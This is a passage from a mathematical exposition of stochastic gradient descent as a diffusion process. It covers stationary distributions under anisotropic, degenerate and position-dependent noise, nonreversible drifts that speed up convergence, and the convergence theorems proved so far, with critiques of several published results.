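They also show that the gap disappears if the starting distribution can be any density. For example, suppose the probability of starting further than x from the minimum falls only like x^(−0.1). Distances shrink like exp(−λt), so the share of runs still far away falls only like exp(−0.1λt). The usual random initialisations do not have such heavy tails.

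Arnold and Erb prove the corresponding bound for relative entropy, chi-square distance and a family of measures between them. For relative entropy it reads

KL(t) ≤ c·exp(−2λ_min t)·KL(0),

with a constant c > 1 that does not depend on the start. No larger exponent is possible, because a stationary Gaussian shifted along the flattest direction converges at exactly this rate.

The constant is necessary because convergence can be slower at first. For constant D, the earlier derivation for the chi-square distance becomes

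dχ²/dt = −2 ∫ ∇rᵀD∇r p∞ dw.

The rotating current drops out of this equation, so a Poincaré inequality does not account for it. The inequality guarantees a rate equal to the smallest eigenvalue of DS⁻¹, which is 0.93 in the example, although the true rate is 1.

The difference grows with the correlation c between the noise components. The table uses D = T(1 c; c 1) with the same H. Its last column gives the smallest constant for which the entropy bound with the true exponent holds for all initial distributions with the correct covariance but the wrong mean.

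| Correlation c | Rate from the Poincaré inequality | True rate | Constant in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Even a constant of 9 delays convergence by only ½ log 9 ≈ 1.1 time units, or 11 steps at η = 0.1. The mean loss at stationarity is T in every row.

### Directions without noise

In the last row, the noise acts only along the diagonal, so it never directly changes the difference w₁ − w₂. The stationary distribution still has a density, with covariance T(1 2/3; 2/3 1/2). This is because the slope pulls the two parameters back at different speeds after a push along the diagonal, which creates a difference between them.

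This takes time. If all runs start from one point, the variance of w₁ + w₂ initially grows like 8Tt, while that of w₁ − w₂ grows only like (2/3)Tt³. Relative entropy shows a similar delay for some starts. If the runs start with the stationary covariance but a mean of (2, 1), the relative entropy is (3 − 12t³)/T to leading order, so it barely changes at first. Momentum SGD showed the same cubic delay because its noise acts only on the velocity.

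The slope cannot help if the noise-free direction is an eigenvector of H. Suppose Dv = 0 and Hv = λv. Multiplying the stochastic equation by v gives

d(v·W) = −λ(v·W) dt.

This component goes to zero in every run and keeps no randomness, so there is no stationary density. Arnold and Erb show that when all curvatures are positive, a stationary density exists if and only if no eigenvector of H lies in the null space of D.

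If several directions have the same curvature, every combination of them is an eigenvector, so the condition is harder to meet. With m directions of equal curvature, the noise must span at least m dimensions, because otherwise some combination of those directions receives no noise.

Barbieri and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample with H = I and D = (1 0; 0 0). The parameters w₁ and w₂ evolve independently. In a run that starts at (x, y), w₁ has mean x·exp(−t) and variance 1 − exp(−2t), while w₂ is exactly y·exp(−t). As t grows, the distribution of w₁ approaches a standard Gaussian and w₂ decays to zero. The limiting distribution lies entirely on the line w₂ = 0, so it has no density in the plane.

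Overparametrised linear regression with weight decay behaves the same way. Suppose there are fewer examples than parameters, and let v be perpendicular to every input. Changing w along v affects no prediction, so the slope along v comes only from the penalty (α/2)|w|² and is the same for every batch. SGD therefore multiplies the component of w along v by exactly 1 − ηα at each step. Without weight decay, this component never changes, so each starting value gives a different stationary distribution.

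If the starting distribution has a density, the chi-square distance and relative entropy with respect to such a limit are infinite at all times. Barbieri and colleagues instead prove convergence in Wasserstein distance when the parameters split into two groups that do not interact. In the first group, H and D satisfy the condition on null directions, and the second group has positive curvature but no noise. The limit is a Gaussian in the first group and a single point in the second. They assume that the starting distribution has finite second moments and, within the first group, a finite chi-square distance from the Gaussian.

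For a quadratic loss whose curvatures are all positive, the theorem covers every constant, degenerate D. To make the split, we put all eigenvectors of H that receive no noise into one group. Because H and D are symmetric, the directions perpendicular to these eigenvectors form a separate group that satisfies the condition.

The rate printed with the theorem is too fast because it contains the largest curvature among the noise-free directions instead of the smallest. For example, if the noise-free curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the mean in the flatter direction decays only like exp(−0.01t). The correct rate is λ_min for averages of functions with bounded slope and 2λ_min for second moments.

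Comparing two paths, as in the isotropic case, gives the rate more directly and without a chi-square assumption. Constant noise cancels from the difference between the paths even when D is anisotropic or degenerate, so the earlier bound W(t) ≤ exp(−mt)·W(0) still holds for any loss whose curvature is at least m everywhere. For a quadratic loss, m is λ_min.

### Adding a current to speed up convergence

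The rotating current in the example speeds up convergence slightly. A process without the current but with the same D and stationary distribution would have drift −DS⁻¹w and converge at rate 0.93 instead of 1. If the noise correlation were 0.99, the current would raise the rate from 0.11 to 1.

We can also add a current on purpose. Take isotropic noise and an antisymmetric matrix A, meaning Aᵀ = −A, and change the drift from −∇L to

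−(I + A)∇L.

With two parameters, the matrix A = (0 j; −j 0) turns the gradient by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by j. The extra flow −A∇L runs along the level curves of the loss, on which the Gibbs density is constant. The flow is also divergence-free, so it leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged for any loss, quadratic or not.

Lelièvre, Nier and Pavliotis (2012) solve the quadratic case in *Optimal non-reversible linear drift for the convergence to equilibrium of a diffusion*. The rate is now the smallest real part among the eigenvalues of (I + A)H. The trace of AH is zero, so these eigenvalues still add up to Tr(H), and the smallest real part cannot exceed the mean eigenvalue of H. They prove that an A reaching this limit always exists and give an algorithm for constructing one.

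For the earlier loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the limit on the rate is 0.505, about 50 times the original rate of 0.01. Any j above 4.95 reaches this limit. At η = 0.1, errors shrink by a factor of e in about 20 steps instead of 1,000. Convergence is faster because the current moves training runs from the flat direction into the steep one, where the slope quickly pulls them back toward the minimum.

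Early on, error also passes from the steep direction to the flat one. At j = 7, an initial error of 1 in the steep direction temporarily produces an error of 4.5 in the flat direction. Lelièvre and colleagues bound such effects by a constant that grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For the square root of the chi-square distance, their bound contains this ratio to the power 3.5 (ten million here) times a factor that depends on the number of parameters.

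In an example by Arnold and Erb, a rotation speeds up convergence under anisotropic noise. The diffusion matrix is (1/4 0; 0 1), and the drift combines a slope, whose curvatures are also 1/4 and 1, with a rotation of strength 4. The stationary distribution is a standard Gaussian with or without the rotation, but the rotation raises the convergence rate from 1/4 to 5/8, the mean curvature. The relative entropy falls in waves as the runs spiral inwards through directions with strong and weak noise.

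Ordinary SGD gains much less from this method, because its noise is part of the gradient. Multiplying a batch gradient by I + A also multiplies its noise. With two parameters and isotropic gradient noise, the temperature rises by a factor of 1 + j², which is 50 at j = 7. Restoring the original distribution takes batches 50 times as large, so even with 50 times fewer steps, the total number of single-example gradients stays about the same. The full gain is available only if we add noise separately, as in the Langevin algorithm, and the gradient noise is small compared with the added noise.

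*Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (Ohzeki, 2026) applies the idea to models of training. Once the continuous-time rate reaches its limit, as it does for any j above 4.95, a stronger current no longer improves it, and in practice a strong current requires small steps. With the curvatures above, j = 100 makes the discrete updates unstable unless η is below about 0.01. Ohzeki therefore uses an actor-critic algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning, to find the strength that minimises the error remaining after a finite time plus a penalty on the added force.

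In a Gaussian test problem, the learned strength agrees with the optimum calculated from Lyapunov equations. Ohzeki also tests the method on a double well, but neither benchmark involves training a neural network.

The same paper suggests that Adam, which rescales each parameter's step much as AdamW does, already generates currents. To sample a Gibbs distribution with detailed balance, Adam would need noise matched to its rescaling and an additional drift term, and the standard version has neither. Ohzeki proposes analysing Adam's speed as a combination of better-scaled steps and circulating flow. But Adam's currents need not preserve the stationary distribution, so they could change where the runs settle as well as how fast they settle.

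## Noise that changes with position: which distribution is stationary

With constant noise and a quadratic loss, the stationary distribution is Gaussian, whatever the shape of the noise. When the noise changes with w, the distribution can have heavy tails, put much more probability near one of two equally good minima, or collapse onto the points that fit the data perfectly.

### The noise-induced drift

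Expanding the derivative of Dp in the probability current gives

J = −p(∇L + ∇·D) − D∇p,

where ∇·D is the vector with components ∑ⱼ∂ⱼDᵢⱼ. The term −∇·D is the noise-induced drift. It accounts for the movement of probability towards quieter regions, although an individual run has no such tendency: a step from any given point still equals −η∇L on average.

If the earlier example of a flat loss with stronger noise on the left has a wall at each end, Dp is constant at stationarity. When the noise variance is four times as large in the left half as in the right, the density is therefore four times as high on the right, and 80 per cent of runs are there. Under a Gibbs distribution, half of them would be on each side.

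### When the current is zero

Setting J = 0 and solving for the density gives

∇log p = −D⁻¹(∇L + ∇·D),

if D is invertible. The left-hand side is a gradient, so the right-hand side must be one too. Detailed balance therefore requires a function U with

∇U = D⁻¹(∇L + ∇·D).

If U exists and exp(−U) has a finite integral, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−U). *Lost in Retraining* (2025) applies the same condition to models repeatedly retrained on their own output.

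With one parameter, U always exists, because every continuous function is the derivative of another. The density is

p ∝ (1/D) · exp(−∫ (L′/D) dw).

The noise along the whole path between two minima now affects how many runs each one holds. For example, the earlier double well (w² − 1)²/4 could have D = 0.05 to the left of the barrier and 0.025 to the right. The exponent falls by 0.25/0.05 = 5 from the left minimum to the top, then rises by 0.25/0.025 = 10 from the top to the right minimum. This net rise of 5 and the factor 1/D make the density at the right minimum about 300 times that at the left. After accounting for the right peak being narrower, the right minimum holds about 99.5 per cent of the runs, although both minima have the same loss and curvature.

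With several parameters, U need not exist. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions but varies in strength, so that D = T(w)I. The condition becomes

∇U = ∇L/T + ∇log T.

The second term is always a gradient, but the first is a gradient only if ∇T is parallel to ∇L everywhere, which means that T is constant along each connected level curve of the loss. Within a basin, T must then depend only on the loss, though the function can differ between basins. The stationary density is proportional to (1/T)·exp(−∫dL/T). This is a Gibbs density only if T is constant or has the form T = a + k·exp(L/a), which gives exp(−L/a).

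If T is not a function of the loss, probability circulates. Let L = ½(w₁² + w₂²) and D = (1 + δw₁²)I. For small δ, solving the stationary equation to first order gives a flow with velocity

j = J/p ≈ (δ/2) · ( w₁(1 − w₂²), w₂(w₁² − 1) ).

Probability flows outwards along the w₁ axis, where the noise grows, and returns along the w₂ axis, forming one loop in each quadrant.

Anisotropic noise can still satisfy the condition. In the earlier linear regression with two independent standard Gaussian inputs, the noise is anisotropic everywhere except at the best fit. The problem is rotationally symmetric about the best fit, so D⁻¹(∇L + ∇·D) points directly away from it, with a length that depends only on the distance a from it. This vector field is therefore a gradient, and the stationary density is proportional to (1 + 2a²)^(−5/4 − B/(2η)). If the two inputs have unequal variances, the condition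 fails at small learning rates.

### A power law in one dimension

In the earlier example with random slope and curvature, L′ = λw and the batch gradient has noise variance v + Γw². Since v and Γ already include the factor 1/B, the diffusion coefficient is D = (η/2)(v + Γw²). Inserting this into the one-parameter formula gives

p ∝ (v + Γw²)^(−1 − λ/(ηΓ)).

The centre of this density looks roughly Gaussian at small learning rates. Far beyond |w| = √(v/Γ), where the curvature noise dominates, the probability that |w| exceeds x falls like

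x^(−1 − 2λ/(ηΓ)).

The variance is infinite if this exponent is −2 or higher, which happens when ηΓ ≥ 2λ. Larger batches make the tails thinner because Γ is proportional to 1/B. In one-parameter linear regression with a standard Gaussian input and half the squared error as loss, λ = 1 and Γ = 2/B, so the diffusion has infinite variance once η ≥ B. At η = ½ and B = 1, the diffusion's tail probability falls like x⁻³, and the exponent for SGD itself is about −2.9.

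*Power-law Dynamic arising from machine learning* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) derives the same density. It states that the variance is infinite when the exponent of (v + Γw²) is at least −1/2, but the correct threshold is −3/2. At −1/2 the density would not even have a finite integral.

The model comes from Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*. They measured the total gradient noise around minima of a plain convolutional network and of ResNet18, a deeper image classifier, and found that it grew roughly quadratically with distance from the minimum. Their Fokker-Planck equation uses ∇·(D∇p) as its diffusion term, which leaves out the noise-induced drift, so their exponent is −λ/(ηΓ), without the −1. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) also omits this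 drift from its probability current.

Omitting the drift has the same effect as evaluating the noise at the end of each step instead of the beginning. SGD computes its gradient before it moves, so the equation should include the drift. The exact variances for λ = 1 and Γ = 3.2 confirm this.

| η | Power of x in the tail | Final variance, SGD | Diffusion | Diffusion without the noise-induced drift |
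|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −63.5 | 0.00511v | 0.00508v | 0.00525v |
| 0.1 | −7.25 | 0.0633v | 0.0595v | 0.0962v |
| 0.4 | −2.56 | 1.25v | 0.56v | infinite |
| 0.7 | −1.89 | infinite | infinite | no stationary density |

If the slope noise and curvature noise are correlated, with covariance c, the noise variance becomes v + 2cw + Γw². The mean position stays at the minimum, because the average slope is zero at stationarity, but the peak of the density moves to −ηc/(λ + ηΓ), on the side where the noise is smaller. With λ = v = c = 1, Γ = 3.2 and η = 0.1, the peak is at −0.076 and the standard deviation is 0.24. In the networks that Meng and colleagues measured, c was close to zero.

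*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists position-dependent noise as an alternative to the α-stable model of heavy tails. It mentions that heavy-tailed gradients in language models may also come from Zipf's law, by which a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

### Does SGD minimise a different potential?

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, proposed a general replacement for the Gibbs picture. They define a potential from the stationary density p∞,

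Φ(w) = −(η/2B) · log p∞(w),

and show that training lowers

F(p) = (mean of Φ under p) − (η/2B) · (entropy of p)

until p reaches p∞. If the noise is isotropic and constant, Φ is proportional to the loss and F is the usual free energy. In general, Φ differs from the loss, and a circulating current can remain at stationarity.

Their proof assumes that the velocity of this current, j = J/p∞, has zero divergence, but stationarity only requires that the current J itself has zero divergence. The two conditions agree if the flow runs along curves of constant density, as it does for a quadratic loss with constant noise. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026), which fits stochastic equations to movement data, also distinguishes the general condition from a stricter one, which it adopts.

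The assumption can easily fail. It fails in the example with four loops, where the divergence of j is (δ/2)(w₁² − w₂²), and in the double-well example that Chaudhari and Soatto use to illustrate it. Their flow circles the origin, but the curves of constant density are not circles, so the flow crosses them. They use this example to argue that SGD can settle into cycles around a saddle point. However, the drift they chose is not the gradient of any loss. If it were, the process would have no current, because the noise in the example is isotropic and constant.

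The result about F holds without the assumption. Apart from an additive constant, F is η/(2B) times the relative entropy of p with respect to p∞. With r = p/p∞, the current changes the relative entropy at the rate ∫J·∇r dw. Integrating by parts gives −∫r∇·J dw, which is zero because ∇·J = 0 for any stationary current. Relative entropy therefore never increases under any Fokker-Planck equation with a positive stationary density.

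This generality also limits what the theorem can predict. Φ is defined from the stationary density, so we cannot use the theorem alone to find where SGD settles. Kunin and colleagues note that Chaudhari and Soatto gave no explicit expressions for the modified loss or the currents. Chaudhari and Soatto do give a formula linking Φ to the loss and the noise, but it contains another unknown, an antisymmetric matrix that varies with w.

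They further claim that Φ does not depend on η/B, so that this ratio only sets the weight of the entropy. The one-parameter power law contradicts this. If a single example has noise variance v₁ + Γ₁w², then

Φ = ( λ/(2Γ₁) + η/(2B) ) · log(v₁ + Γ₁w²).

The term η/(2B) comes from the noise-induced drift and disappears only in the limit of small steps or large batches.

Chaudhari and Soatto also conclude that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops. Zero divergence does not guarantee closed loops when there are four or more parameters. For example, a flow that rotates at speed 1 in one plane and √2 in another has zero divergence but never returns exactly to its starting point.

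They measured strongly anisotropic noise. In small image classifiers with about 13,000 to 27,000 weights, the rank of the noise covariance was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the number of weights. Its eigenvalues looked almost the same after 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training, so they inferred that the noise was nearly constant. But eigenvectors can rotate while eigenvalues stay the same, and the experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed large changes in the noise, the curvature or both.

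To look for loops, they trained a small network for 100,000 epochs and recorded its weights after each one. The weights moved slowly and stayed correlated over long periods, unlike Brownian motion. Slow movement through flat directions would produce the same pattern even without a current, so this is weak evidence for loops.

### Noise that vanishes at a perfect fit

If a network is large enough to fit every training example exactly, the squared-error loss can reach zero. Each example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output, so at zero loss every example's gradient is zero, and so is the noise. A run that reaches such a point stays there at any learning rate. Every probability distribution over these points is therefore stationary.

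Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type Part II*, studies a simple model of this situation, in which the noise is isotropic and its variance is proportional to the loss: Σ = σL·I. Then D = qL·I with q = ησ/(2B). Since the strength of the noise depends only on the loss, the zero-current condition holds, and

p ∝ L^(−1 − 1/q).

The stationary density is a power of the loss instead of an exponential of it. If the loss cannot reach zero, as in L = L₀ + ½λw² with L₀ > 0, this is the power law from before. If it can, the density is infinite wherever the loss is zero, and its integral may be infinite too.

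Which case applies depends on the number c of directions perpendicular to the set of perfect fits. For a network with one output, c is typically the number of training examples. Suppose that the curvature is λ in each of these directions, and let r be the distance to the set. Near the set,

d(mean of log r)/dt = −λ + qλ(c − 2)/2.

The first term is the drift due to the slope. The second is the net effect of the noise. Sideways noise in c − 1 directions increases r, while noise along the radius lowers the mean of log r. For q below 2/(c − 2), runs converge to the set, and each stays at the point it reaches. The final distribution then depends on the starting distribution and on the path of each run. For q above this threshold, the noise drives runs away from the set, and the density has a finite integral near it. With only one or two directions perpendicular to the set, runs always converge.

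For 1,200 examples, the threshold is q = 0.0017. When q is above this threshold, the density must also have a finite integral far from the origin. For a network with d parameters and a bounded set of perfect fits, Wojtowytsch's conditions can hold only if the loss grows faster than |w|^(2d/c). With 11,330 parameters, this exponent is about 19, so the case with a normalisable density is not realistic for such a network.

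As q falls to the threshold from above, the distribution collapses onto the perfect fits and gives each one a weight that depends on its curvatures. In Wojtowytsch's theorem, this weight is the integral of (νᵀHν)^(−c/2) over all unit vectors ν perpendicular to the set of perfect fits, where H contains the curvatures in those directions. Writing the Gaussian integral of exp(−xᵀHx) in polar coordinates shows that the weight equals a constant times 1/√det H, the same as for constant isotropic noise at low temperature. Wojtowytsch concludes instead that the two kinds of noise prefer flatness differently, but bases this on an example with c = 2 in which the integrand has the power −½ instead of −1.

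The model also leaves out the shape of the noise, as Wojtowytsch acknowledges. Suppose a network has the same loss at two points. At the first, it is slightly wrong on all 100 examples, and at the second, it is badly wrong on only one. The noise spans up to 99 directions at the first point but only one at the second.

### Exact solutions for small networks

In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) keep the exact noise covariance and solve very small networks. Their simplest two-layer network predicts uwx from an input x, with loss (uwx − y)² for a target y. Doubling u and halving w leaves the loss unchanged.

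Let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. The gradients are wg for u and ug for w. To first order, a step changes u² and w² by the same amount, −2ηuwg, whichever examples are in the batch. The noise therefore cancels from u² − w². The second-order terms remain and give

d(u² − w²)/dt = −(η/B) · Var(g₁) · (u² − w²),

where g₁ is the derivative for a single example. Gradient descent without noise would keep u² − w² constant in continuous time, and isotropic noise would make it spread without limit. SGD drives it to zero. The stationary distribution lies on the lines |u| = |w| and has no density in the plane. A Gibbs distribution does not exist here, because the loss stays constant along infinitely long curves.

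Ziyin and colleagues prove a similar law for larger networks with this symmetry, including those with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In a simulation with 200 hidden units, the gradient noise of the two layers became equal, but the sizes of their weights became only approximately equal.

On the line u = w, the problem has one parameter and the zero-current formula applies. The result depends on what happens near zero, where both the slope and the noise are proportional to u:

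d(mean of log |u|)/dt = 2·( E[xy] − (η/B)·Var[xy] ).

If x and y are positively correlated, runs move away from zero when η/B is below E[xy]/Var[xy]. Above this threshold, they collapse to u = w = 0 and learn nothing. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian and y = 0.1x plus independent noise of variance 1, the threshold is 0.1/1.02, or about 0.098, so SGD with B = 1 and η = 0.1 fails to learn this weak relationship. Just below the threshold, a higher learning rate makes the parameters fluctuate less, whereas under a Gibbs distribution it would make them fluctuate more.

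The stationary distribution is also not unique. A run that starts at u = w = 0 stays there, so any mixture of a point mass at zero and the positive solution is stationary. No stationary density exists for negative products uw, because its integral near zero would be infinite.

The second layer also changes the tails. In one-parameter linear regression, the density falls as a power that depends on η/B, and the mean loss can be infinite. With two layers, the density of the product uw falls as uw to the power −7/2 for every learning rate and batch size, so the mean loss is finite whenever the positive solution exists. The power is fixed because, at large values, the noise grows too fast for the slope to affect it.

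### Deep linear networks with and without label noise

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that multiply the input by K weight matrices in a row. The target is also a matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits it into independent components, or modes, of different strengths. Let s be the strength of one mode in the target and a its strength in the network. If the layers are balanced and the modes do not mix, each a obeys its own one-dimensional equation, with noise variance proportional to

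(η/B) · ( 2(s − a)² + σ² ) · a^(4 − 4/K).

Here σ² is the variance of label noise, which is random error in the training targets. Without label noise, the variance of the SGD noise is zero at a = 0, rises, and then falls to zero at a = s. With two layers, it peaks at a = s/2, when the network has learned half of the mode.

The zero-current formula gives the stationary distribution. Without label noise, the density near a = s has an infinite integral, so all the probability collapses onto s, where gradient descent would also end. This is another case of noise that vanishes at a perfect fit, with a single perpendicular direction. The collapse onto s requires a small enough η/B. A two-layer mode collapses to zero instead once η/B exceeds 1/s, by the calculation for the network uwx adapted to the loss used here.

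With label noise, the noise remains positive at a = s, and the distribution there is approximately Gaussian with variance

(ηK/2B) · σ² · s^(2 − 2/K).

For two layers, s = 1, σ² = 0.1 and η/B = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.03.

Corlouer and colleagues compared three kinds of noise in simulations without label noise: SGD, Gaussian noise with the position-dependent covariance of SGD, and isotropic Gaussian noise of constant strength. They recorded the strength of the largest mode at the end of training. The SGD runs all ended at the target value of 1. The position-dependent Gaussian noise left some spread, and the isotropic noise left more. They attribute the spread under position-dependent noise to the simulation's time steps, and it did shrink with finer steps.

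This supports position-dependent noise as the better model of where SGD ends up, but the diffusion matched SGD's speed less accurately. In another experiment, SGD took about 200 units of training time to learn all the modes, while the simulated diffusion took about 30.

For training with label noise of variance 0.1, they show only the SGD runs and do not repeat the comparison with the other two kinds of noise. The runs spread out into a roughly Gaussian distribution, as predicted. Isotropic noise may do better here, because with label noise the noise along a learned mode is nearly constant. But that noise's strength still depends on s, so a single temperature would not fit modes of different strengths.

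## Convergence and escape when the noise is not isotropic: what is proved

For most losses and noise covariances, nobody has a formula for the stationary distribution. Barbieri and colleagues study the Fokker-Planck equation with the true covariance Σ(w), which changes with w and leaves some directions without noise. They prove that a stationary distribution exists and bound how long a run spends near a minimum. For non-convex losses, convergence to a stationary distribution is much harder to prove.

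### A stationary distribution exists but may not be unique

The existence theorem has three conditions:

- The matrix root √Σ(w) is bounded, and it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two points.
- Far from the origin, w·∇L(w) ≥ α|w|^γ for some α > 0 and γ ≥ 2.
- For any two points v and w, (∇L(w) − ∇L(v))·(w − v) ≥ −c₀|w − v|, which limits how strongly the slope can push two runs apart.

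Logistic regression with weight decay meets all three conditions. Linear regression fails the first, because its gradient noise grows in proportion to the distance from the best fit.

Barbieri and colleagues prove the theorem by adding isotropic noise, which gives a unique stationary distribution, and then letting the added noise go to zero. The slope far from the origin keeps all these distributions from spreading out, so some sequence of them has a limit. This limit is stationary for the original equation, but it can be concentrated on points or lines and have no density.

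The limit need not be the only stationary distribution. One example is the double well L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 with two training points whose losses are L(w) ± √32·√(1 + w²). With η = 0.1 and B = 32, the diffusion coefficient is D = 0.05w²/(1 + w²). All three conditions hold, but the slope and the noise both vanish at w = 0, so the diffusion cannot cross from one well to the other. SGD cannot either, unless it starts beyond |w| = 3. Each well has its own stationary density, a point mass at zero is also stationary, and so is any mixture of the three. By symmetry, adding isotropic noise and then removing it selects the mixture with half of the runs in each well. The distribution of runs that start in the left well never approaches that mixture.

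### An exact decay formula that gives no rate

Suppose a stationary density p∞ exists, and let r = p/p∞ as before. Inserting p = r p∞ into the probability current gives

J = rJ∞ − p∞D∇r,

where J∞ is the current in the stationary state. The chi-square distance therefore changes at the rate

dχ²/dt = 2 ∫ ∇r·J dw = ∫ ∇(r²)·J∞ dw − 2 ∫ ∇rᵀD∇r p∞ dw.

Integrating the first term by parts moves the derivative onto J∞, whose divergence is zero, so this term vanishes. The rest has the same form as the earlier identity for constant D. Barbieri and colleagues derive this result for noise that varies with position and may be degenerate.

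A rate requires a weighted Poincaré inequality: for some λ > 0 and every smooth function f,

∫ ∇fᵀD∇f p∞ dw ≥ λ × (variance of f under p∞).

Then χ² falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt). Barbieri and colleagues give exp(−λt), a weaker bound with half the rate. The inequality is hard to check because it involves p∞, which is usually unknown, and it can be false. If a fixed direction v receives no noise anywhere, the function f(w) = v·w makes the left-hand side zero. In the two-well example with half of the runs on each side, a function that is −1 on the left and 1 on the right also makes it zero. If all runs start on the left, χ² approaches 1 and stays there.

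A false inequality does not always mean slow convergence, as the earlier quadratic example with perfectly correlated noise showed.

Convergence to a stationary measure has been proved for some combinations of degenerate noise and non-quadratic loss. The kinetic equation for momentum has degenerate noise, and its convergence proofs cover many non-quadratic losses. Convergence has also been proved under degenerate noise when the loss is strongly convex. Barbieri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, no proof existed for degenerate noise and a non-quadratic loss, which is too broad if taken literally.

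### Convex losses and least squares

Let every curvature of the loss be at least m > 0, and drive two paths with the same Brownian motion. If the noise varies with position, it no longer cancels completely from their difference. Suppose √D changes by at most s times the distance between two points, measured by the root of the sum of its squared entries. Itô's formula then shows that the mean squared distance between the paths shrinks at a rate of at least 2(m − s²), so

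W(t) ≤ exp(−(m − s²)t) W(0),

where W is the Wasserstein distance to the stationary distribution. The noise may be degenerate, and the loss need not be quadratic. Since s² is proportional to η/B, the condition m > s² holds whenever η/B is small enough. This covers logistic regression with weight decay.

Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic differential equations models for least-squares stochastic gradient descent*, prove convergence rates for linear regression, both for training on a fixed dataset and for training on a stream of new examples. In each setting, they cover data that some w fits perfectly and data that no w fits perfectly. A perfect fit exists if there are at least as many parameters as examples and the inputs are in general position, or if the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs.

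A short calculation for SGD with B = 1 shows why both cases converge. If w* fits every example, the error e = w − w* changes at each step to

e − η(x·e)x,

where x is the input. Let |x|² be at most K. The squared error then falls by at least η(2 − ηK)(x·e)². On average, (x·e)² is at least μ|e|², where μ is the smallest positive curvature, as long as w* is the perfect fit that the run can reach. The mean squared error therefore shrinks by a factor of at most

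1 − η(2 − ηK)μ

per step. With η < 2/K, SGD converges to a perfect fit exponentially fast at a constant learning rate.

If no perfect fit exists, one can compare two runs that see the same examples. The targets cancel from the difference between the runs, which follows the equation for e, so the runs approach each other at the same rate. The distribution therefore converges in Wasserstein distance to a stationary distribution with positive spread. For training on a fixed dataset, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien write the noise of the diffusion as a matrix that is linear in the prediction errors, so the same cancellation works in continuous time.

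For example, let the input be (√2, 0) or (0, √0.02) with equal probability. The curvatures are then 1 and 0.01, and K = 2. At η = 0.1, the bound guarantees that the distance shrinks by a factor of e within 1,111 steps. Gradient descent without noise takes about 1,000 steps.

Convergence in Wasserstein distance does not imply that all averages converge. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien show that, when no perfect fit exists, the distribution has no heavy tail at any finite time but develops one in the limit. This happens in the earlier model with random slope and curvature, where the mean of |w|^n under the diffusion obeys an equation with leading rate −nλ + ηΓn(n − 1)/2. With λ = 1, Γ = 3.2 and η = 0.1, this rate is negative up to n = 7 but equals +0.96 for n = 8. The eighth moment is therefore finite at every time but grows like exp(0.96t), even though the variance converges.

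### Adding isotropic noise to every step

For non-convex losses, Barbieri and colleagues propose a modified algorithm:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηgₖ(wₖ) + ηzₖ,

where zₖ is Gaussian with covariance δI. The added noise contributes a temperature of ηδ/2 in every direction, so the diffusion matrix becomes D + (ηδ/2)I and is no longer degenerate.

This makes a general convergence theorem available. Porretta (2022), in *Decay rates of convergence for Fokker-Planck equations with confining drift*, studies how much the average of a function at time t still depends on the starting point. His proof compares two starting points. If at least one is far out, the slope pulls it back towards the origin. If both are in the central region, isotropic noise makes the averages from the two points agree. Once no average depends on the start, the distribution has converged. For the modified algorithm, the result is

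∫ (1 + |w|²)^(k/2) |p − p∞| dw ≤ K exp(−ωt),

where k > 0 sets how heavily distant runs count and K now depends on the starting distribution. The theorem needs the same growth conditions as the existence result. If the slope grows more slowly than |w|, with γ < 2, Porretta's method gives a power of t instead of an exponential for weights of this kind.

Barbieri and colleagues remark that K grows without bound as δ goes to zero, while ω depends only on α and k. The claim about ω is wrong. Suppose all training examples in the double well are identical, so that the added noise is the only noise. The conditions then hold with the same α for every δ. But lowering δ lowers the temperature, which shrinks the spectral gap of the double well exponentially, so no positive ω works for all δ.

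Porretta derives convergence of the distribution by duality from an estimate for averages, and he allows both constants in that estimate to depend on the strength of the isotropic noise. His proof first chooses ω small in terms of α and k alone, which may explain the remark, but a later step reduces it further. Following the constants through that step gives a value for ω that is exponentially small in 1/δ, although Barbieri and colleagues also say that ω cannot be computed because the proof is not constructive.

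Adding this noise is therefore of little practical use for large models. If weight decay gives every direction some curvature, the added noise raises the mean loss near a minimum by about ηδ/4 per parameter. To keep the total increase below 0.01 with 11,330 parameters, the added temperature must be below 0.0000018. Runs would then take about 10²⁴⁶ times as long to cross a barrier of only 0.001, unless the gradient noise helped them cross.

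### How runs gather around a minimum

More is known about the start of training. Barbieri and colleagues call this the drift regime, because the slope moves the runs more than the noise does. Suppose the curvature is at least λ within a distance 2R₀ of a minimum, and the noise variance Σ there is at most σ in every direction. They follow a ball around the minimum whose radius shrinks like

R(t) = R₀ exp(−λt/2).

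The slope alone carries runs inwards faster than the ball shrinks, so only noise can push them out. For d parameters, the share of runs within 2R(t) at time t is at least the share that started within R₀, minus

9.3 · (σd²/(λR₀²)) · (η/2B) · (exp(λt) − 1).

Their general result lets the outer radius be any fixed multiple of R(t). The factor d² comes from a loose estimate in the proof and can be improved to d.

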